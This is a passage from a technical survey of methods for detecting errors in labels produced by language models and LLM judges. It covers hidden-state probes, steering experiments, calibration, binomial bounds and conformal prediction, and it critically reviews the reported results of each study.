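They think centroids work well because the two groups have similar shapes and differ mainly in position. Using two or three centroids per group instead of one made the results worse on Qwen2-7B, which fits this explanation. The groups are also separated before any compression. Centroids in the full space reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, but only after all components were put on the same scale. Without this step, GPT-2's AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, because a few components with large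 values dominated the distances.

Centroids also need few labels. On GPT-2, 25 labelled answers gave an AUROC of 0.69, which the researchers describe as 90% of the performance with full data. Guessing would score 0.50, however, and 25 labels gave about 70% of the improvement over guessing that full data gave. About half of the answers were incorrect, so 25 of them would include about a dozen errors. If a labelling model is right 90% of the time, someone would have to review about 125 of its labels to find that many.

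### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

All these results concern answers that the researchers supplied. A verifier has to judge labels that the model produced, which is harder. When a model reads an incorrect answer that it would not have given, its hidden state may reflect the conflict between that answer and its own prediction. This conflict is missing when the model produced the wrong answer itself.

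In one experiment by Cho and colleagues on commonsense multiple-choice questions, the centroids had an AUROC of 0.957 for answers supplied to Qwen2-7B, but only 0.688 for answers the model had generated. This test covers one model and about 200 generated answers, but it is closer to label checking than anything else in the paper. Even with supplied answers, the probe's large advantage over the model's output probabilities is mostly limited to TruthfulQA, and a probe trained on that dataset alone does poorly on others.

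### What steering and erasure test

A probe can predict errors from a feature that plays no part in causing them. To test for a causal role, Cho and colleagues changed the hidden states while the model was writing. They took the probe's direction *w*, scaled it to length 1, and added a multiple of it at every token:

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*

Qwen2-7B normally got 56% of 617 new TruthfulQA questions wrong. Pushing its hidden states towards "incorrect" raised the error rate to 61%, and pushing them towards "correct" lowered it to 52%, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. Pushing them in random directions changed the rate by less than one point. This is good evidence that the direction between "incorrect" and "correct" affects the model's answers, although the model still got more than half of the questions wrong even when pushed towards "correct".

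The abstract attributes the 9.1-point effect to six models, but the effects ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The smallest was for Gemma-2-2B, where the random directions moved the error rate 3.1 and 4.5 points in the opposite direction, so chance could explain it. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the reference list of correct answers than with the list of incorrect ones, so steering could have changed some scores by changing the wording of answers without making them more accurate.

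In the erasure test, the researchers removed the correctness direction from the stored hidden states, and detection fell to chance in all five models tested. They note that removing one direction is in theory enough to defeat a linear probe for any two-way distinction, so this result was almost certain. The test also measured only the probe's performance, so it doesn't show that the language model needs the direction to answer correctly. The researchers also swapped parts of the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers, and concluded that at most five dimensions have a causal role. But they ran this test on stored vectors and measured whether a classifier's prediction flipped, so it is weak evidence about what causes the language model's own answers. Of the three tests, only steering changed what the model wrote.

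### Probes that check a judge's verdicts

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues at Meta (2025) had language models judge which of two responses was better. The judge wrote out its reasoning, described how uncertain it was, and then gave a verdict. A linear probe read the judge's hidden state at the last token, usually from a middle layer, and estimated the probability that the verdict was right.

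The researchers trained the probe with the Brier loss, the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. This loss rewards calibration. If verdicts of a certain kind are right with frequency *q*, the expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the loss is lowest when *p* = *q*. For verdicts that are right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30.

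The training data came from PPE, a collection of about 23,000 comparisons, some with objectively correct answers and others with human preferences. The researchers tested the probes on held-out PPE cases and on two other datasets, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They compared the probe with the confidence that the judge stated in words and with a vote among ten repeated verdicts. These are the expected calibration errors, averaged over six judges:

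| Dataset | Stated confidence | Ten-sample vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, objective answers | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

The probe has the smallest error on the first three datasets and the largest on RewardBench. RewardBench is easier, so the judges are right more often than they were on the probe's training data, and the probe's probabilities are too low. The judges' own confidence is usually too high, but on this dataset it is closer to their accuracy. Radharapu and colleagues argue that underconfidence is desirable where a false assurance could do serious harm, as in medicine. But it also means that more correct verdicts go to human reviewers, and the same probe would be overconfident if the new cases were harder than the training cases.

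The probe was well calibrated but did not rank verdicts well. On JudgeBench, its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. For five of the judges, it ranked verdicts better than every other method tested, but never by more than 0.02. For the weakest judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was barely better than guessing. The probe resembles Verifier B from the earlier example, whose probabilities were accurate on average but could not be used to identify the wrong labels.

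These scores are far below the 0.91 to 0.97 that Cho and colleagues found for models of similar size on TruthfulQA. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the lower scores fit the drop they saw when a model's own answers replaced supplied ones. The judges also described their uncertainty before giving a verdict, which the researchers intended to help the probe. Some of the signal may therefore come from hedges in the text, which a text-based verifier like RepV could also use.

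### Errors near the boundary between two labels

The probes above learn to separate right labels from wrong ones. A verifier can instead learn the boundary between the labels themselves and treat cases close to it as doubtful. Choi and Weber (2026) tested this in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment and compared the answers with human labels. For every pair of emotions, such as anger and sadness, they fitted a hyperplane that separates the hidden states of correctly labelled comments.

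When a model confused two emotions, such as by labelling an angry comment as sad, the comment's hidden state tended to lie between the two rather than resemble that of a typical sad comment. Misclassified comments were closer to the hyperplane than correctly labelled comments held out of training. In early layers, the misclassified comments were slightly closer to the human label, and in late layers to the model's answer.

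The researchers' verifier used the distances from all layers to predict whether a label was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.87 for Mistral-7B and 0.82 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with calibration errors of about 0.01. The gain in accuracy was smaller. For Gemma, the verifier was right 77.6% of the time, against 69.4% for a rule that called every label wrong. That rule does well because only 14% to 21% of the models' labels were correct.

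The method also depends on the human label, which is unknown in practice. For each error, the researchers measured the distance to the hyperplane between the model's label and the human label. Without the human label, a verifier would have to compare the model's label with every other emotion, and the researchers don't report how well that works. A compliance check with two labels avoids this problem because it has only one boundary, between compliant and non-compliant. The emotion study gives a reason to try the method on such a check, but the published scores may not carry over.

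### Reading the hidden states of a reasoning trace

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, so a verifier has to choose which of thousands of tokens to use. CLUE, which Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, developed at Tencent, uses two: the markers at the start and end of the reasoning. It subtracts the first hidden state from the second at every layer, to isolate what changed during the reasoning. It then compares the result with the average change for past successes and the average change for past failures:

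distance = (1/*L*) Σ ‖Δ*ₗ* − *Vₗ*‖

Here *L* is the number of layers, Δ*ₗ* is the change at layer *l*, *Vₗ* is the average change in one of the two groups, and Σ sums over layers. The researchers computed the averages from 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

CLUE classified solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, as right or wrong with an accuracy of 78% to 85%. This is impressive for solutions by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which got 45% of its attempts right on the 2024 problems and 35% on the 2025 problems, so labelling every solution "wrong" would be 55% and 65% accurate. A second model, Polaris-4B, got 79% and 75% right, and CLUE was only about two points more accurate than labelling every solution "right". On questions from fields such as law, physics and finance, CLUE's accuracy was 59% to 60%. The published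 counts for the smaller model appear to show 1,263 correct and 2,737 incorrect solutions to these questions, in which case labelling every solution "wrong" would be 68% accurate, which is better than CLUE.

Liang and colleagues also found that the groups separated well in two models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and poorly in two trained only to imitate examples. They suggest that a model needs feedback on its failures before its hidden states distinguish them. The four models differ in other ways too, so this remains a hypothesis.

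A verifier may also be detecting difficult questions rather than errors in particular answers. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) fitted classifiers to hidden states at different points in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. The classifiers performed best near the end of a solution, but they were already better than guessing at the first few tokens, when the hidden state can reflect little beyond the question. Knowing that a question is hard still helps to decide which labels a person should check, but it doesn't help to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

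HSRM, by Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, removes this shortcut by comparing several solutions to one problem. It collects the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and passes the sequence to a network with about 2 million parameters, which gives the solution a score *s*. For each pair of a correct solution *i* and an incorrect solution *j*, the training loss is

log(1 + e^−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*))

This is small when the correct solution scores much higher. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, HSRM's AUROC among solutions to the same problem was 0.69 to 0.72 for Qwen3-1.7B, depending on which hidden states it received. A verifier of similar size that used only the text scored 0.52, but it had to learn language from scratch, while HSRM started from the hidden states of a trained model. On the hardest problem sets, a text-based verifier with 7 billion parameters outperformed HSRM.

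HSRM's performance also depends on which hidden states it uses. When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length before answering, HSRM's AUROC was 0.67 with hidden states from the whole trace and 0.88 with only those from after the reasoning had ended. Li and Zhu suggest that states in the middle of a trace can reflect mistakes that the model later corrects.

HSRM's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change training. The scores are therefore not probabilities, and a system that checks one label at a time would need another set of labelled cases to convert them into probabilities of error.

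### Access, labels and computation

| Design | Hidden states used | Labelled cases in the study | Work for each new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two centroids | One layer, last token | 25 or more | Two distances |
| Judge probe | One layer, last token | Thousands of verdicts | One weighted sum |
| Emotion boundaries | All layers, averaged over tokens | At least 50 for each pair of emotions | One distance per layer and pair |
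| CLUE | All layers, two tokens | 20,000 solutions | Two distances per layer |
| Boosted decision trees (Piotrowski and colleagues) | Five layers, last 16 tokens | Solutions to 1,000 questions per dataset | 80 predictions, then their average |
| HSRM | Last layer, end of each step | 1,600 to 32,000 solutions on GSM8K | One pass through a small network |

The strongest argument for these designs is that they need little extra computation, because they reuse hidden states that the labelling model has already computed. A ten-sample vote, by contrast, requires running the whole model ten times. Li and Zhu estimate that HSRM needs about 100,000 times fewer operations per solution than the 7-billion-parameter text verifier. However, the software that runs the labelling model must save the hidden states, and Piotrowski and colleagues warn that extracting them can slow generation considerably.

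Labels are harder to get for compliance checks than for mathematics. An answer key can mark thousands of solutions automatically, which is how CLUE and HSRM obtained their training data. A person usually has to decide whether a contract or an agent's conduct complies with a policy, unless someone has written a formal rule, as in RepV. The simpler designs are therefore more practical for compliance checks. The labels also apply to only one labelling model. Radharapu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each judge and note that further training of a judge may make its probe out of date.

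All the designs require access to hidden states, which rules out closed models such as o1-mini. A workaround is to pass the closed model's text through an open model and use the open model's hidden states. Liang and colleagues tried a version of this with two open models, using Nemotron-1.5B's hidden states to choose among solutions written by Deepseek-7B. Accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 76.7% to 80.0%, a difference of one problem. But a verifier built this way has no access to the computation that produced the label and, like RepV, depends on what the labelling model wrote.

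## The view that reliability must come from testing on held-out data

The centroid methods, CLUE, and HSRM all produce scores, but these scores are not error rates. Researchers who take the third view therefore treat any score as unproven until someone compares it with reference labels on cases that were not used to build it. These cases form the *calibration set*.

On this view, a guarantee doesn't depend on where the score comes from. Suppose a labelling model gets 10% of cases wrong and a verifier accepts half of its labels at random. A test on the calibration set would accurately show an error rate near 10% among the accepted labels, even though the verifier hasn't reduced the error rate. If a verifier that uses hidden states accepts the same number of labels with only 1% wrong, the same test would show that too. A better representation lets more labels pass at a given error rate, but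 the test is still needed to measure that rate.

### Turning scores into error rates

The simplest way to recalibrate a score is *binning*. A developer sorts the calibration cases into groups with similar scores, finds the error rate of the labels in each group, and applies that rate to every later case that falls in the group. In the flight-booking audit, for example, each of the two labels can be a bin. The judge was wrong on 121 of its 159 "violation" labels and 4 of its 48 "no violation" labels. A new "violation" label would therefore get a 76% chance of error, and a new "no violation" label an 8% chance.

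Error rates estimated from small bins are unreliable. With 4 errors in 48 labels, a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 2% to 20%. Narrower bins can separate cases more finely, but each contains fewer labels, which makes its estimated error rate less reliable.

A *fitted curve* needs fewer cases because the developer has to estimate only one or two numbers. Platt scaling, introduced in 1999, uses the logistic probe's formula but replaces *w*·*h* + *b* with *a*·*s* + *b*, where *s* is the verifier's raw score. The developer chooses the *a* and *b* that make the outcomes in the calibration set most probable. Temperature scaling adjusts only *a* and keeps *b* at 0. For example, a logistic probe with a raw score of 2 gives an 88% chance of error. If the probe is overconfident on the calibration set and the best value of *a* is 0.5, temperature scaling lowers that chance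 to 73%.

When *a* is positive, the curve doesn't change the AUROC. A single curve can also hide differences between groups. If the flight-booking judge's score didn't depend on which label the judge gave, one curve would assign the same chance of error to "violation" and "no violation" labels, even though the true rates are very different.

### Bounding the errors among accepted labels

Binning and curve fitting both produce estimates, which can be too low by chance. In *selective classification*, the system labels only the cases whose score passes a threshold and abstains on the rest. A developer can then calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the accepted labels.

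The developer fixes the threshold, applies it to the calibration set and counts *k* errors among the *n* accepted labels. If the cases are independent draws from the same population as later cases, *k* follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% upper bound is the error rate *p* at which *k* or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

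C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases from *n*. With no errors, only the first term remains, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 400 accepted labels with no errors, the bound is about 0.75%. With 4 errors in 400, the observed error rate is 1%, but the bound is 2.3%.

By the same formula, someone has to check at least 59 accepted labels to support a bound of 5% on the error rate, and at least 299 to support a bound of 1%, even if none of the labels is wrong. Rare labels need a separate bound. If 400 checked labels contain no errors, and 380 are "complies" and 20 are "violates", the bound for the "violates" labels alone is 14%.

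The calculation assumes that the developer chose the threshold without looking at the errors. Suppose the true error rate among accepted labels is 0.75% at every threshold. Each threshold then has a 5% chance of showing no errors in 400 labels. If the developer tries 20 thresholds, each on its own 400 labels, the chance that at least one shows no errors is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Thresholds tried on the same calibration set share many accepted cases, so the chance is smaller, but picking the threshold with the lowest observed error rate still makes the bound too optimistic.

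One correction is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each bound can have only a 0.25% chance of being too low, so zero errors in 400 labels gives a bound of 1.5% instead of 0.75%. Another is to choose the threshold on half of the cases and calculate the bound on the other half. The developer can also fix an order in advance, from strictest to loosest, and test each threshold at the full 5% until one fails. However, if the strictest threshold accepts too few cases to pass, the procedure stops immediately. RepV apparently chose its threshold of 0.8 after comparing test results, so it would have needed one of these corrections.

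### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels and controls how often that set contains the reference label. For a compliance check, the set can contain "complies", "violates", both or neither. The usual version works as follows:

1. For every calibration case, compute a *nonconformity score*, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the reference label.
2. Choose an allowed miss rate α, sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the cutoff τ.
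3. For a new case, compute the score of each possible label and keep every label that scores τ or less.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 5%, τ is the 95th smallest score. If τ is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. A case with probabilities of 90% and 10% gets a single label, while a case with 60% and 40% gets both.

The method relies on *exchangeability*: the calibration cases and the new case must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the 99 calibration scores and itself. It is at or below τ if its rank is 95 or lower, which happens 95% of the time. The coverage statement is

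P(reference label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds for any score, however badly calibrated. A poor score only makes the prediction sets larger. But a change in the cases, such as a new rule, can break exchangeability.

The 95% coverage applies to all cases together, so a company that automates only the single-label answers can't assume that 95% of them are right. Suppose 40% of cases receive both labels and the rest receive one. The two-label sets always contain the reference label, so all the misses, up to 5% of cases, can fall among the other 60%. As many as 5/60, or 8.3%, of the single-label answers can then be wrong. If 80% of cases received both labels, the figure would be 25%.

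Coverage is also an average over compliant plans and violations. If 10% of plans are violations, the sets could contain the right label for every compliant plan but only half of the violations, and overall coverage would still be 95%. *Label-conditional* conformal prediction addresses this by calculating a separate cutoff for each reference label. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, which falls to 0.7 points with 999 cases. These coverage figures don't determine the chance of error for any single case.

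### Similarity-Distance-Magnitude verification

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, February 2025) set a stricter target, called *index-conditional calibration*, for the labels that a system accepts. Among accepted cases, the system must be right on at least 95% of those it gives each label, and on at least 95% of those that truly belong to each label. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 cases, of which 950 comply and 50 don't, and labels them all "complies". It is right on 95% of them, but it fails the target because it gets every violation wrong.

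A small network, the *adaptor*, compresses the hidden states of a language model into a vector with 1,000 components and gives a score *zᵢ* to each possible label. The system uses the label with the highest score instead of the language model's answer. The adaptor can also act as a verifier if the two possible labels are "right" and "wrong". The system then calculates three quantities.

*Similarity*, *q*, is the number of consecutive training cases, starting with the nearest to the new case, that the adaptor labelled correctly and with the same label as the new case. If the three nearest meet both conditions and the fourth doesn't, *q* is 3, regardless of more distant cases.

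*Distance*, *d*, depends on how far the new case is from the nearest training case. For each true label, the system finds the share of calibration cases that were farther from their nearest training case than the new case is from its own. It uses the lower share as *d*, so if the shares are 80% for violations and 60% for compliant plans, *d* is 0.6. Despite its name, *d* is close to 1 for a case near the training data and 0 for one farther away than any calibration case.

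*Magnitude* is the adaptor's score *zᵢ*, which depends on how far the case lies from the boundary between the labels. The combined formula is

P(label *i*) = (2 + *q*)^(*d*·*zᵢ*) / Σ (2 + *q*)^(*d*·*z_c*)

with the sum over all possible labels *c*. An ordinary model uses the same formula with the constant *e* in place of 2 + *q*, and with *d* = 1. The effect is clear when two labels' scores differ by 2:

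| Similarity | Distance | Probability of the higher-scoring label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula | Ordinary formula | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 98 | 1 | 99.99% |
| 98 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 98 | 0.1 | 72% |
| Any | 0 | 50% |

This handles the remote case at (−10, −8) in the earlier example, because its distance value would be 0 and its probability would therefore fall to 50%.

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, simplified the rule for accepting labels in September. The system first lowers the similarity of cases with uncertain labels:

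*q*′ = min(*q*, (2 + *q*)^P(chosen label))

If *q* is 98, for example, *q*′ is 98 when the probability is nearly 100% and 10 when it is 50%. The system then raises a cutoff on *q*′ step by step, removing the calibration cases that fall below it. At each step, it groups the remaining cases by true label and finds the 5th percentile of the probability they received for that label. It stops when this percentile is at least 95% for every label, and uses the percentiles as the labels' thresholds. A new case must pass both the *q*′ cutoff and the threshold for its predicted label. If no cutoff meets the 95% condition, the system rejects every case.

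The search has the same problem as the binomial bound, because it tries many cutoffs on one calibration set and keeps the first that passes. Schmaltz also uses the calibration set to decide when to stop training and which of ten trained adaptors to keep. The 95% is therefore a target that needs testing on new data, not a guarantee like the binomial bound. The February version makes some allowance for luck by lowering its estimates when few calibration cases resemble the new one and raising the cutoff when it varies across the ten adaptors.

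The rule is also sensitive to individual training cases. If the nearest one has the wrong reference label, *q* is usually 0 and the system rejects the new case, even if the next hundred neighbours support its label.

Schmaltz tested the September version on two tasks. For the first, he trained and calibrated the system on 18,000 film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on 1,583 other reviews and 4,750 social-media posts. For the second, the system learned to tell true statements from false ones using 6,000 statements, mostly built from templates, and he tested it on 245 written by a language model. The posts and the model-written statements both differ from the training data.

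The table gives the results for Phi-3.5-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Each cell shows the share of cases accepted, followed by the accuracy on whichever true label had the lower accuracy. The target was 95%. The conformal method accepted a case when its set contained exactly one label.

| Method | Film reviews | Social-media posts | Generated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, model's own output | 90%; 91% | 79%; 58% | 75%; 79% |
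| Conformal sets, model's own output | 89%; 92% | 77%; 59% | 49%; 82% |
| Temperature scaling, ordinary adaptor | 83%; 99% | 7%; 60% | 36%; 38% |
| Conformal sets, ordinary adaptor | 90%; 98% | 32%; 46% | 52%; 26% |
| Similarity-Distance-Magnitude | 68%; 99% | under 2%; 100% | 12%; 100% (true statements only) |

The conformal result on film reviews is a real example of the misreading described above. Single-label answers from the model's own output were right on 92% of positive reviews, even though the test reviews came from the same source as the calibration set.

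On unfamiliar data, the other methods kept accepting labels whose accuracy was far below the target. Schmaltz's method accepted few wrong labels because it accepted few labels overall. It accepted labels for about 30 of the 245 generated statements, all of them true. With no errors in 30 labels, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 10%, and there is no evidence about the method's accuracy on false statements.

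The results for a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, are less clear-cut. On the posts, accuracy on the negative ones was 94.87%, which is consistent with 37 correct out of 39. On the generated statements, no cutoff met the 95% target, so the system rejected them all. At a target of 94%, it accepted 19% of them, but its "false" labels were right only 80% of the time.

These figures support using the method to detect that cases have become unfamiliar. They don't show that it can label unfamiliar cases well, and a system that rejected everything would also have met the target. On film reviews, the method's caution led it to accept 15 percentage points fewer labels than temperature scaling on an ordinary adaptor, with no gain in accuracy. Combining the three quantities did help compared with using distance alone, since the full method accepted 68% of the reviews, while a version that scaled the adaptor's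 scores only by *d* accepted 54% at the same accuracy.

The system has to store the vectors of all its training cases and search them for each new case, but this lets a reviewer look at the past cases that support a label, which would be useful in a compliance check. Developers can also add newly labelled cases without retraining the adaptor. Schmaltz works for Reexpress AI, a company that makes data-analysis software, and no one else appears to have published a test of the method.

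### Geometry-calibrated abstention

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) keeps the conformal cutoff but uses it to decide whether a model should answer a question. The paper separates the decision rule from the score, so the rule can be used with any measure of uncertainty.

The rule first computes an uncertainty score for the model's answer to each of *n* calibration questions. It sets τ at position ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉ in the sorted list, and the model answers a new question only if its score is at most τ. By the rank argument above, the share of questions that the model answers is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). To limit the error rate among those answers, the researchers use Bayes' rule:

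P(correct | answered) = P(answered | correct) · P(correct) / P(answered)

They replace each term with a value from the calibration set. If *c* of the *n* answers are correct, and the cutoff keeps a share 1 − β of the correct ones, the bound is

P(correct | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)) · *c*/*n*

For example, suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 calibration questions correctly, and the cutoff keeps half of all the answers, including 375 of the correct ones. The formula then gives a bound of about 75%.

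The researchers call this a finite-sample guarantee, but *c*/*n* is only an estimate of the model's true accuracy. With 1,000 questions, a model that is right 47% of the time could plausibly get 500 right, and using 47% in the formula lowers the bound to 70%. The share 1 − β is also an estimate from the same questions. The binomial method avoids both problems. Of the 500 answers that the cutoff keeps, 375 are correct, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 72% on their accuracy. This bound needs no correction for the choice of cutoff, because the cutoff depends only on the scores and not on which answers are correct.

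For the score itself, Xu and colleagues look at how hidden states change inside the model. Each layer first brings in information from earlier tokens, in a step called attention. A second part, the MLP, then adds a vector that it computes from the current token's hidden state alone. Other research suggests that the MLPs store most of a model's factual knowledge, so the researchers expect correct answers to depend more on what the MLPs add. They measure three things at each layer:

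- *Contribution* is the share of the new hidden state that comes from the MLP, including what reaches the current token from earlier ones.
- *Rotation* is the angle by which the hidden state turns. Making a hidden state longer multiplies the scores of all possible next tokens by the same factor, so only a change of direction can put a different token first.
- *Alignment* is the angle between the hidden state and two average directions, one from questions the model answered correctly and one from questions it got wrong.

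For a model with 30 layers, this gives 236 numbers per token. The researchers calculate the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to those of correct answers and to those of incorrect ones. They give the two distances and the model's original confidence to a set of decision trees, which estimates a corrected confidence for each token. The answer's uncertainty score combines these estimates into a *perplexity*, which is low when the tokens have high confidence.

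They tested the score on six question sets with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. These are the AUROCs:

| Question set | Geometry score | Best of eight other scores | Plain perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Simple Questions | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
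| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The geometry score ranks first on every set, though its lead on CommonsenseQA is negligible. Its largest gain over plain perplexity is on TruthfulQA, where Cho and colleagues also found a large advantage for hidden states. Distance alone doesn't explain the results, because one of the eight other scores also measures distances among hidden states and did worse than guessing on three sets.

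Labelled data may explain part of the geometry score's lead. The researchers used 80% of each question set to build the score and 10% for calibration, while most of the other scores in this table needed no labelled answers. They report trained versions of the other scores separately. When they shuffled each kind of geometric measurement in turn, the AUROC fell by a similar amount each time, so the trained score uses all of them.

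On average, 75.0% of the answers given were correct, the highest figure among the scores tested. That average mixes question sets of different difficulty, so users can't expect the same accuracy on a new task. Three language models helped decide which answers counted as correct, so the bound partly describes agreement with those models. The experiments cover questions rather than compliance labels. All these results come from the method's developers, and it is unclear whether another group has repeated them.

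### Judges and agreement with people

A developer who wants a judge to agree with people can use the binomial bound with human labels as the reference. If people disagree with 20 of the 400 verdicts that pass a fixed threshold, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate for such verdicts is about 7%. The bound applies only to agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set, because other reviewers might apply the same policy differently.

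Recent work on judges often uses conformal prediction to put a guaranteed interval around a judge's overall rating. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) cites examples from 2025 and 2026, but its own method applies to judges that check a response against a list of yes-or-no criteria and add up the results. In one of its examples, an anxious user asks for help with an interview. The judge wrongly credits a curt reply with an empathetic tone, and this error makes the curt reply beat a warm one by four criteria to three.

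To give less weight to doubtful judgments, they ask the judge about each criterion in six different wordings, which resembles the policy rewording that Weng and colleagues used to expose unstable labels. If five of the six answers are "pass", the vote is "pass" with an average of 5/6, which is 1/6 away from full agreement. The method compares this gap with the gaps between average and reference label on about 2,000 calibration judgments. The weight is

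(1 + number of calibration gaps at least as large) / (number of calibration judgments + 1)

If 500 of 2,000 calibration gaps are 1/6 or more, the weight is 501/2,001, or about 0.25. The researchers prove that, for exchangeable cases, the chance that a vote is correct and has a weight of α or less is at most α. For example, at most 5% of judgments are correct votes with a weight of 0.05 or less.

This protects correct votes from being ignored, but it doesn't limit how often the judge is wrong. When all six answers agree, the gap is 0. Every calibration gap is at least that large, so the weight is 1 whether the vote is right or wrong. This matters for judges like the flight-booking one, whose labels were consistent but mostly wrong.

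Exchangeability is also doubtful in these experiments. Pan and colleagues took their calibration judgments from a separate collection, which can differ from the benchmark on which they use the weights, although they argue that its many subject areas support the assumption. The 2,000 judgments also came from only 200 prompts, and judgments about the same prompt probably share errors, so they provide less independent evidence than 2,000 judgments about different prompts would. The researchers report that the weights consistently improved agreement with human preferences on five benchmarks compared with equal weights. This is evidence that the weights are useful, but the theorem does not guarantee that agreement.

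## Do latent representations add information that the output lacks?

A binomial bound or a conformal cutoff works with any score, so hidden states are only worth collecting if they separate wrong labels from correct ones better than signals that are easier to obtain. Researchers disagree about whether they do. *Inside-Out* (2025) argues that language models encode factual knowledge that they don't express. It defines a model as having this hidden knowledge if some function of its internal states ranks answers better than every external function, which uses only what the model expresses. In three language models, the internal score measured more knowledge than every external score tested, by a relative average of 40%. The definition covers all possible external functions, but an experiment can only try a few, so a better external score could shrink the gap.

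Others think that hidden-state detectors mostly capture information already present in the prompt and the output. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies supporting this view. One traced much of the accuracy of probes to superficial patterns in the questions. The other predicted a model's correctness from past answers about as well as probes fitted to that model did.

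### What each representation can contain

Some of this can be settled without an experiment. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token *v* from the final hidden state *h*:

P(*v*) = e^(*u_v*·*h*) / Σ e^(*u_w*·*h*)

Here *u_v* is a fixed vector for token *v*, and the sum runs over all tokens *w*. The probabilities are a function of *h*, so *h* contains at least as much information as they do. It can contain more than the probabilities of the two labels, because the relative probability of "safe" and "unsafe" depends only on (*u*_safe − *u*_unsafe)·*h*. For example, if *u*_safe − *u*_unsafe is (1, −1), the hidden states (3, 1) and (7, 5) both give a value of 2, so "safe" gets 88% of the two labels' combined probability. If the model's past errors all lie near (7, 5), a probe on *h* can detect errors that the labels' relative probabilities don't reveal.

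This advantage is smaller if a detector has access to the probability of every token. A current model's vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the hidden state *h* has components, so these probabilities give enough equations to solve for *h*. The last layer's hidden state therefore adds information mainly when a detector uses only a few token probabilities, as detectors normally do.

A single hidden state can also contain less information than other signals. In a middle layer, the vector at one token doesn't determine the output, because later layers add information from other tokens. Asking the model the same question ten times shows where different lines of reasoning lead, and the full text of a long policy may include an exception that one vector doesn't capture.

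Strictly, the text contains all the information in the hidden states, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it on the same text and get the same vectors, apart from rounding. Hidden states are useful because the model has already used its billions of parameters to do a computation that a small verifier could not learn from the text with a few hundred labelled cases. They should therefore be judged by how much they improve a small verifier that already has all the other available inputs.

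RepV uses a text embedding, which does not include the labelling model's internal states. A verifier built on such an embedding can only use patterns in the text, such as a hedge in the rationale or a kind of plan that the labelling model tends to misjudge.

### Adding hidden states to a full set of output signals

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this improvement directly in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two cybersecurity tasks. In identifier recall, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. In multiple choice, it picks one of four answers.

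The researchers divided the information available without hidden states into five blocks. For Qwen, the table includes the AUROC of a detector trained on each block alone.

| Block | Identifier recall | AUROC | Multiple choice | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Identifiers in the response | 0.983 | Chosen letter | 0.488 |
| Form | Length, format, number and position of identifiers | 0.666 | Option lengths and shared words | 0.533 |
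| Text | Full response | 0.929 | Text of the chosen option | 0.530 |
| Generation | Token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated confidence | 0.802 | Letter probabilities, agreement among samples | 0.826 |
| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | 0.646 | Question and all options | 0.578 |

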